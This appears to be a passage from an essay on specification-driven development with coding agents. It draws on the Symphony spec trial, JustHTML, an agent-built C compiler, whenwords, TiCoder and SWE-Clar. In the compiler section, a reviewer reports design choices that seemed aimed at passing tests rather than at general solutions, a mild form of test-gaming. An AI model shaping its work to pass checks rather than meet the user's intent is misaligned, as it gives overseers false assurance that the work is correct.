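The programmer Gabriella Gonzalez applied the skeptical argument to coding agents in *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on her blog Haskell for all. Her main example is Symphony, an OpenAI system that assigns tasks to coding agents. OpenAI publishes a specification for it and invites people to have an agent build it in any language.

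Gonzalez found that much of this document is code in disguise. It lists every field of a database record and gives the startup procedure in pseudocode. Another passage gives the waiting time, in milliseconds, before the system retries a failed task:

delay = min(10,000 × 2^(attempt − 1), maximum).

With the default maximum of five minutes, the waits are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, then 300 seconds each time. Someone who cares about these exact delays can't write a specification of them that is much shorter than the program.

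Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, which she prompted Claude to fix. The program then ran without error messages but made no progress on the test task of creating an empty code repository. She concluded that the specification was no simpler than code and was not a reliable way to produce it.

She also doubted that a longer specification would be worthwhile, since this one was already a sixth the size of OpenAI's own implementation. But that is still much shorter than the code, and the specification takes less time to write if each of its lines takes less than six times as long as a line of code. Some of it is also redundant, because one section deliberately repeats the settings to help coding agents.

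The comparison isn't quite fair, because the specification in Gonzalez's trial did not produce a working program, and nobody knows how much would have to be added to it. One attempt in a fairly uncommon language is also weak evidence of how often such builds fail. The retry formula would be about as long in any language, so the saving must come from other parts, where the writer can state a result and leave the method to the agent.

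Gonzalez's other example is YAML, a format for settings files. It has an extremely detailed specification and a shared set of tests, yet she notes that most YAML software doesn't fully conform. This shows that a detailed specification doesn't guarantee a correct program, but it fits badly with her title, because if the specification were already code, implementing it shouldn't be so hard.

### Easier to check than to do

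Sorting shows how much shorter a specification can be. If *a* is the original list and *b* the sorted one, two conditions are enough:

- *b*₁ ≤ *b*₂ ≤ … ≤ *b*ₙ.
- Every value occurs in *b* exactly as often as in *a*.

Neither condition contains a method. Merge sort, a standard method, splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then combines them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items:

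```python
def merge_sort(items):
    if len(items) < 2:
        return items
    middle = len(items) // 2
    left = merge_sort(items[:middle])
    right = merge_sort(items[middle:])
    result = []
    while left and right:
        smaller = left if left[0] <= right[0] else right
        result.append(smaller.pop(0))
    return result + left + right
```

A computer could also use the two conditions to sort a list by trying every possible order until one satisfies them. Twenty different items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second. Merge sort needs fewer than 100 comparisons. Trying every order is an extreme case of the slow programs Parnas described, but it spares the person who wrote the conditions the work of finding a faster method.

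Even two conditions leave room for mistakes. In *The Specification Spectrum*, Livshits recommends testing general properties on thousands of random inputs. The example given, a test for sorting, checks only the first condition, so a function that always returns an empty list would pass.

Brooks made exceptions to his skepticism for sorting and for some systems that solve differential equations. In these areas, a few parameters describe the problem, many methods are known, and experts have worked out rules for choosing among them. He could not imagine this extending to ordinary software. Language models have since learned methods for a huge range of tasks, so a lack of known methods and of rules for choosing among them is less of an obstacle, but many problems still take more than a few parameters to describe.

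A user interface is one of them. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported that hundreds of agents had written a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week. Willison (2026) tried the browser and, in *11 posts tagged "conformance-suites"*, noted faults visible in the screenshots. The name on a tab was garbled, and a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button. On Willison's own site, a closing quotation mark appeared incorrectly several times.

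A person can spot such faults at a glance, but it is hard to write a check that would have caught all three. A rule that no icon may be larger than its button might catch the plus sign, but not the quotation mark. A tool could compare each screen with a picture of the correct one, but somebody would have to design a picture of each screen at every window size, which is much of the work of designing the interface.

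### Programs built against existing tests

The strongest evidence that specifying a program can be less work than writing it comes from projects that started with a conformance suite, a large shared set of tests that defines correct behavior for a standard. Emil Stenström used one to build JustHTML, a Python program that turns the text of a web page into a structure a browser can work with. According to Friendly Bit's *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, most of the difficulty is in handling broken pages, where the tags don't match, such as `<b><p></b></i>`.

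Stenström's agents wrote all the code, and he admits he still doesn't know HTML properly. The finished program has about 3,000 lines and passes all of the more than 8,500 tests. None of the other programs he compared passed 90 percent, and html5lib, the project the tests came from, passed 88 percent. Unlike Gonzalez's YAML example, this suggests that agents can sometimes follow a detailed standard better than earlier programmers did.

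It still took Stenström a couple of months of spare time. The first version to pass all the tests was three times slower than html5lib, and the tests did not measure speed. He eventually threw that version away and started again from the design of a faster program. Later he had an agent delete code that no test used, which cut one part from 786 lines to 453. He then worried that he had deleted too much, so he had the agent generate random broken pages. Some of them crashed the program, and he added a test for each crash.

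Porting JustHTML to another language took much less work than writing the original. Willison (2025) reports in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2* that the port needed two initial prompts and a few small follow-ups. The agent worked for 4.5 hours, and Willison spent part of that time on other things.

The table compares these two projects with four larger or more demanding ones. LibJS runs JavaScript inside the Ladybird browser, Bun runs it outside a browser, and gotree is a set of tools for biologists. The C compiler translates C programs into instructions for a processor.

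| New program | What already existed | Time and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| JustHTML | Over 8,500 tests | A couple of months of spare time | Passes all of them |
| JustHTML in JavaScript | About 9,200 tests and JustHTML | 4.5 hours | Passes 9,200 tests |
| C compiler, 100,000 lines | Several test suites and the compiler GCC | 2 weeks, just under $20,000 | Passes 99% on most suites |
| LibJS in Rust, 25,000 lines | A standard test suite and the old version | 2 weeks | Output identical to the old version's |
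| Bun in Rust, over 1 million lines | Tests with a million checks and the old version | 11 days, about $165,000 | In use since June 2026 |
| Copy of gotree | The original program, to run but not to read | 14 hours, $251 | Passes 2,000 of 2,001 tests |

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that a small team would have needed a full year for the same rewrite. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and built the model, so he had a reason to be pleased with the result. Even if his estimate is only roughly right, the speedup is well beyond Brooks's factor of ten, as one would expect when the concepts already exist and only the language changes.

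The gotree copy comes from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR in which models must rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code. Epoch AI estimates that a person without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree. The models may have seen the original code during training, though memorization doesn't seem to explain most of the results. The top score at the benchmark's launch in mid-2026 was 56 percent, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent, Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466*, so models are improving quickly at these tasks.

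### Where the human work went

The C compiler shows how much work can remain even with good tests. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked without supervision for two weeks in early 2026. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He warned that if the checks are not nearly perfect, "Claude will solve the wrong problem".

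The test suites were not enough when the agents tried to compile Linux, because it was one giant task and all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug. Carlini then had GCC compile most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled one or more of its files, so agents working with different files could look for different bugs. GCC served as the test oracle, and people had spent decades building it.

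The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor but still relied on GCC for one early step on one of them. Its own assembler and linker, which do the last steps of the translation, were buggy. The programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimizations turned off. Near the end of development, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

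Compiler experts were nevertheless fairly impressed. *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (The Shape of Code, 2026) found the code surprisingly well organized, based on a few hours of reading. Lattner's *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) compared the compiler to the work of a strong team of undergraduates, but also found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests rather than building general solutions. Newer models might do better.

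Somebody also had to write the suites. JustHTML has 8,500 tests for 3,000 lines of Python, and each test contains a broken or unusual page and the correct way to read it. If a test takes five minutes to write and check, which is a rough guess, the whole suite takes over 700 hours. Writing the tests was probably at least as much work as writing the code.

Breunig says in *The Rise of Spec Driven Development* (2026) that creating the tests is by far the hardest part of starting a spec-driven project, and that this is why so many developers borrow existing ones. In a later talk, *Learnings from a No-Code Library* (2026), Breunig repeats a joke that companies will soon give their code away and charge for the tests.

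Borrowing a test suite saves the borrower work. The HTML tests can serve every new program that reads web pages, so the work of writing them is spread over more programs each time somebody uses them. A company with unusual payroll rules has no such suite to borrow.

### A library with no code

*All You Need is Specs?* (Breunig, January 2026) presents whenwords, a library shared as a specification instead of a program. Its five functions turn times into phrases such as "3 hours ago". The library contains about 500 lines of specification, 125 tests and no code. Users paste a short prompt into a coding agent and name the language they want. Claude wrote a working version on the first attempt in every language Breunig tried, including Ruby, Rust and PHP, and he also got a version made of Excel formulas.

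Five functions like these would probably take fewer than 500 lines of code in most languages, so for a single language, writing the specification may well have been more work than writing the code. But the same specification can be used for every language. If it takes *S* hours to write, and programming the library by hand takes *C* hours per language, the specification starts to save time after about *S*/*C* languages.

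Sharing a specification creates other work. Everyone who installs whenwords gets different code, which makes bugs hard to reproduce. If someone changes the specification to prevent a bug in one language, they need to check that agents still produce correct versions in all the others. Breunig wouldn't use a database built this way, and points out that SQLite has 51,445 tests.

The specification also mistakenly required rounding up in several situations, while three of the tests required rounding down. A user reported the contradiction. An agent could not have satisfied both, and it would presumably have followed the tests, because the installation prompt required every test to pass.

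### When examples cost more than code

Specifying a small function by examples can be more work than coding it. Sobania and colleagues pointed out that writing 100 or more examples may take longer than writing the function itself. The benchmark task Fuel Cost, for example, takes one line of Python, while writing 200 examples at 30 seconds each would take 100 minutes. Working them out by hand would also require knowing the rule and applying it 200 times instead of writing it down once.

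Examples save more work when people can recognize the right answer but can't state the rule, or can state the rule but can't program. They also take little work to provide when someone has already recorded them, as with the old payslips. A language model needs fewer examples because its training supplies much of what they leave out.

Companies sometimes give up their unusual rules to avoid the cost of specifying them. Brooks recalled that in 1960 the buyer of a $2 million computer would pay another $250,000 for a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 machine could not justify that expense, so companies changed their payroll procedures to suit the programs they could buy. The company with the Sunday half-hour could likewise drop its rule, if its agreements with the staff allow it.

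### Experiments with writing the specification first

Few of these projects had a control group. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* (2026) describes a small experiment that did. Five experienced reviewers each looked for mistakes in two AI-written banking programs. They had a detailed specification for one program, with 20 rules (for example, a failed transfer must leave both accounts unchanged), and only a list of the available operations for the other.

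| | With specification | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the mistakes found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a specific rule | 81% | 0% |
| Average time | 48 minutes | 27 minutes |

The specification didn't help reviewers find more mistakes, and checking its rules one by one made them slower. The figure for reviewers without a specification had to be 0 percent, because they had no rules to cite. But they kept remarking that they couldn't tell whether some behavior was intended, which they could have settled by checking the specification.

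Five people are too few to establish much. Even if the specification had no effect on speed, all five would differ in the same direction by chance in one out of 16 such experiments. The finding about mistakes has some further support, since language models doing the same review also found about the same share of the mistakes with and without the specification.

The study also tested whether a specification improves the code. A weak model that wrote a banking program directly had a pass rate of 23.8 percent, and asking for a specification and the code in one prompt made no difference. When the model wrote the specification first and programmed from it in a separate step, the rate rose to 45 percent. There were only four runs, so the increase could be due to chance, and the extra step may have helped regardless of the specification. A strong model gained only about two percentage points.

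On simpler tasks, having the model write a specification first raised its success rate from 59 to 92 percent. Asking it to think about unusual cases first, without writing a specification, raised the rate to 95 percent. Most of the benefit of writing a specification therefore seems to come from thinking about the problem before programming.

These results cover quality and reviewing time, but not the hours needed to write a specification and keep it up to date. According to the article, that work is the main barrier to using specifications.

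### Trying a version first

Brooks thought clients could not specify modern software completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it. He therefore recommended building quick prototypes that handled the main tasks and ignored the exceptions, so that clients could find out what they wanted.

Such prototypes take much less work with coding agents. Breunig first thought of whenwords as an equation in which a specification and tests produce code. He later decided this was wrong, because writing the code raises questions nobody had thought of. He built a tool called Plumb that searches an agent's changes and conversations for decisions, presents them to the programmer for approval, and adds the approved ones to the specification.

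This approach spreads the work of specifying over the whole project but may not reduce the total. According to an O'Reilly article, a vague request seems to save work only until the corrections start, because somebody has to judge each new version. The article predicts that total effort will be lowest somewhere between no specification and a complete one, with more detail for routine data processing and less for exploring new ideas.

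Payroll is routine enough to justify a fairly detailed specification, but an agent could still produce a first version within days and show the manager some payslips. The manager might approve a hundred ordinary ones without seeing one that covers a holiday falling on a Sunday, so how many errors the manager catches depends largely on which payslips the system shows.

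## Finding out intent by asking about examples

If every plausible version of the payroll program would calculate a payslip the same way, the manager's approval of that payslip adds no information. The useful payslips are those on which the versions differ, and either the user or the machine has to find them.

### One example at a time

Test-Driven Synthesis, the real method that a commenter linked to under Google's April Fools' post, lets the user choose the examples. It takes them in order. If the current program handles the next example correctly, the system leaves the program unchanged. Otherwise it usually tries to replace one part of the program so that the new version passes this example and all the earlier ones.

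Perelman and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that should return the first letter of the second word as a capital. The system can combine three operations: `Word` picks a word from a text, `CharAt` picks a character, and `ToUpper` capitalizes it. Positions start at 0, and `a` is the input.

| Example | Required output | Program afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Smith | S | `CharAt(a, 0)` |
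| Amy Smith | S | `CharAt(Word(a, 1), 0)` |
| jane doe | D | `ToUpper(CharAt(Word(a, 1), 0))` |

The first program takes the first character of the whole text, `a`, which works for Sam Smith because both names start with S. For Amy Smith it would return A, so the system replaces `a` with the second word. For jane doe the new version returns a lowercase d, so the system wraps the whole program in `ToUpper`.

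The last example alone would have been enough to specify the program, since nothing simpler in this tiny language turns "jane doe" into D. But the system would have had to find all three operations at once. Easy examples keep each step of the search small, even if a later example specifies the program without them.

A harder task is word wrap, which breaks a text into lines of a given maximum length. It took 24 tests, including these six (a slash marks a line break):

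| Text | Maximum | Required output | What the test adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely longWords | 14 | Extremely / longWords | Break at a space |
| How are | 76 | How are | Only if the text is too long |
| How are you? | 9 | How are / you? | At the last space |
| Hello, how are you today? | 14 | Hello, how are / you today? | At the last space that fits |
| Abcdef | 5 | Abcde / f | Cut a word that is too long |
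| How are you? | 4 | How / are / you? | Repeat as often as necessary |

Some of these tests settle matters of taste. Another user might prefer to let a long word stick out instead of cutting it.

A program could pass all 24 tests with a separate `if` for each one, which would make it a lookup table. To discourage this, the system may add a branch only after failing to satisfy an example without one.

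The system solved 15 text tasks, including word wrap, in under 25 seconds each. Perelman and colleagues also had it play Pex4Fun, a game in which the player reconstructs a secret function from a few examples. After each attempt, a tool compares the player's program with the secret one and produces an input on which they differ. The system solved 72 of 172 puzzles. The tool's tests were enough for 60 of those, but people had to write the tests for the other 12.

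The order of the tests mattered for those 12. When fewer than 30 percent of the pairs of tests had changed order, fewer than half of the attempts failed, and the successful ones took less than three times as long on average. Larger changes often prevented a solution. Of the 60 easier puzzles, 51 could still be solved with the tests in reverse order. Perelman and colleagues admit that they can't define a good order without referring to the finished program, so for harder programs the user needs some idea of how the solution could develop.

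Even after a successful run, Perelman and colleagues write, "only the user can determine" whether the program serves the intended purpose.

### Inputs on which the candidates disagree

The tool in Pex4Fun could find revealing inputs because it had the secret program. Without a secret program, a machine can compare candidate programs with each other. *Information-theoretic User Interaction* (2020) defines a distinguishing input as one on which two programs give different outputs, even though both fit everything known so far. When the user gives the correct output for that input, it rules out at least one of the two programs.

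Three candidates for `leap` passed the tests for 2020 to 2025: `y mod 4 = 0`, the full calendar rule and a table containing only 2020 and 2024. Asking the user about 2027 would be useless because all three return "no". Asking about 2028 would distinguish the table from the two rules, and asking about 2100 would distinguish the rules from each other. To answer, the user has to know the calendar but doesn't have to read code.

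If each answer eliminates half of the candidates, ten questions can single out one of 1,024 candidates, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At that rate, 100 questions would single out one of the 2¹⁰⁰ programs of 100 bits, compared with the 7,400 random tests in the earlier calculation. But there may be no question that divides the candidates evenly, and some candidates are more plausible than others.

Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, allow for both complications. They group programs that behave alike on a fixed sample of inputs. Let *p* be the probability that the system assigns to the right group before the first question, where *p* is at most a half, and suppose that every answer provides at least γ bits of information. The system stops when one group has more than half of the probability, which takes at most

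⌊log₂(1/(2*p*)) / γ⌋ + 1

questions, where the brackets mean rounding down. An even split provides one bit, so for *p* = 1/1,024 the limit is again ten. If one answer to each question is 90 percent likely, γ falls to 0.15 and the limit rises to 60. A language model that already favors the right program can save many questions. With *p* = 1/8 and even splits, three are enough.

The model's probabilities can also lead to the wrong program. This happens exactly when the system gives a wrong group a higher probability than the right one and no question rules out the wrong group. Chan and Cotterell tested the method with six small language models on Python functions with hidden names. Five of the six models did better with the method than when they chose their own questions. With ten starting examples, the best model's accuracy rose from 30 to 41.5 percent. However, the models were overconfident,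 and the system often stopped before it had ruled out a wrong group that it rated most probable.

A question with many possible answers can rule out more than half of the candidate programs. *At the End of Synthesis*, by Shriver, Elbaum and Stolee, describes a user who wants to combine two tables about San Francisco restaurants and drop the rows with invalid locations. After one example, 4,418 programs fitted, but only two were correct. One of the wrong programs dropped a restaurant because of its valid longitude instead of its invalid latitude of 0.

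Their system shuffled the values in the example to make new small tables, ran all the programs on them, and chose the table that produced the most distinct outputs. The user then supplied the right output. Three answers reduced the candidates to 1,324, then 36, then 2, and the two remaining programs did the same thing. Halving the candidates with each question would have taken at least 11 questions. Shriver and colleagues assumed that people find it easier to work out an output than to invent a revealing input, but had not yet tested this.

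The user may not even have to give a whole output. *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017) allows questions about a single element of the output. If the output is a payslip, the question could be about the holiday pay line.

### Four ways to remove duplicates

The request to remove duplicates from a list, which Lahiri uses as an example, has at least four plausible meanings:

| Meaning | [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes | [3, 1, 3, 2] becomes |
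|---|---|---|
| Keep the first copy of each number | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [3, 1, 2] |
| Keep the last copy | [1, 3, 2, 4] | [1, 3, 2] |
| Keep one copy and sort the list | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |
| Drop every number that occurs more than once | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 2] |

Lahiri's list, [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], doesn't show whether the result should be sorted. The list [3, 1, 3, 2] gives a different result for each of the four meanings, so one answer is enough to choose among them.

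But perhaps none of the four programs is right. Someone cleaning up a log of sensor readings may want to delete a number only when it repeats the one directly before it. This user would answer that [3, 1, 3, 2] should stay as it is. That answer eliminates all four programs, which is evidence that the system needs new candidates. If the question had been about [1, 1, 2], the user would have answered [1, 2], and three of them would have remained despite being wrong.

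The method also misses any mistake that all the candidates share, because it finds only the points on which they differ. If every candidate for the payroll program leaves out the Sunday half-hour, no payslip distinguishes between them on that point, and the manager is never asked about it.

A single wrong answer eliminates every correct program. Someone who gets each answer right 95 percent of the time has only a 60 percent chance of getting ten right in a row. Asking again would catch slips, but someone who has misunderstood the question will probably make the same mistake twice.

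### An experiment with 15 programmers

TiCoder asks programmers such questions. A language model writes candidate programs and tests, and the system runs every test on every program. It then shows the programmer the test that splits the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail. The programmer says whether the test should pass, should fail or has no defined result.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried this with 15 people in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*. Each person did three small tasks, with a different kind of help for each. In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. A language model had written the four faulty ones.

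| | No questions | Judge two tests first | Supply the output for two tests first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40 to 84 percent was statistically significant, as were both reductions in mental load. The rise to 64 percent and the differences in time could be due to chance.

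The experiment favored TiCoder in some ways. Fakhoury and colleagues picked the tests in advance so that each exposed one or two of the faulty programs, and a real system may not have such tests. Participants could not edit the code or the request. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but the study lists only six of the 15 as working in industry. All three tasks were single functions that a beginner might write.

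People may also approve a correct answer that they would have got wrong on their own. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0, so the answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have noticed the mistake if the test had given 3 as the answer. An approved test is therefore weaker evidence of intent than it seems, especially for unusual cases.

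To try more tasks, the researchers replaced the user with a program that always answered correctly. On 427 short tasks, GPT-4's success rate rose from 67 to 82 percent after one question and to 84 percent after five. For 13 percent of the tasks, none of the model's 100 candidate programs was right, so asking questions could not have helped.

### Agents that ask before they build

Coding agents can ask questions about whole projects in plain language. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client, a language model that had the full requirements. The agent then built the software without further help.

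| Model | Tasks passed without asking | With questions | With full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Seven other models also took the version with questions, and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 67 percent. Asking helps partly because the tests depend on details no one could guess, such as how to start the program. The agents also misunderstood some of what they heard. Depending on the model, they later gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 percent of the requirements the client had fully explained.

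This study is much larger than TiCoder's, but its client was unusually helpful because it had every answer from the start and another model checked its replies for mistakes. A real client may be busy, forgetful or unsure.

Agents also have to decide when a question is worth interrupting the user. According to *CONTRA* (2026), models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that asks wherever candidate programs disagree produces many unnecessary ones. *ClarEval* (2026) argues that common benchmarks encourage agents to guess what the user wants, and that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones. The Decoder reports that during complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it.

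### Answers that nobody has yet

All these methods work best when the user already has an answer. In *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms*, Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf (2021) point out that "average" is ambiguous and suggest that an ideal synthesizer would discuss such words with the user. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means of 2 and 8 are 5, 4 and 3.2, so one example would usually show which mean the user wants. But the user may never have considered what the average of an empty list should be.

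TiCoder accepts "undefined" as an answer to such questions, though that answer wastes a turn. In one task it picked a test with an empty list. Of 80 candidates, 8 passed the test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. TiCoder ignored the crashes when it ranked the tests, so this one appeared to split the candidates fairly evenly. The correct answer was "undefined", which eliminated no candidates. The answer is still worth keeping because it records that the behavior on an empty list was deliberately left undefined.

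People also discover what they want during the work. The essay *Spec-driven development doesn't work if you're too confused to write the spec* argues that we usually don't understand the rules of our own field until we try to make them precise and find that one rule contradicts another or a rare case doesn't fit. The conversations behind Li and colleagues' tasks are compatible with this. Of the requirements missing from the first request, 69 percent on average came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest later. Some clients may have forgotten to mention a requirement, while others may have formed it after seeing early results. Where clients had changed their minds, the benchmark used only the final version, so the agents never had to deal with the change.

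Suppose the payroll manager approves a payslip that includes the half-hour for someone hired in 1994. Later the manager sees that a colleague hired in 1996 gets nothing extra for the same holiday, and decides that nobody should. The first answer has already ruled out every program that does this. If the manager leaves that answer in place and only rejects the half-hour for someone hired in 1993, a synthesizer can satisfy both answers with a rule that pays the half-hour only to people hired in 1994. Users therefore need a way to review and change their earlier answers.

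Different people may also give different answers. The finance director and an employee hired in 1993 might agree about every payslip except those with a Sunday holiday. A system that asked them both could find that disagreement the way it finds one between two programs, but couldn't settle it. If it asked only the director, it would produce the program the director wants.

### Decisions that no example reveals

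A programmer who talks to a client notices ambiguous words and asks about rare cases. A machine can do much of this by asking the client about examples, which it can find by comparing hundreds of candidate programs. The client's answers don't reveal qualities that the outputs don't show, such as whether maintainers would accept the code.

A good programmer may also ask whether the client needs the program at all. The client could buy a standard payroll program and drop the unusual rules, or consult the staff before their pay changes. Asking the client to choose between two payslips doesn't raise either option, because comparing candidate programs presupposes a decision to build one and a view of whose needs count.

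A coding agent could raise them in ordinary language, but it has little reason to do so on the benchmarks. Li and colleagues' tasks all come from jobs that clients had already decided to pay for. An agent would fail every acceptance test if it persuaded its client not to build the software.
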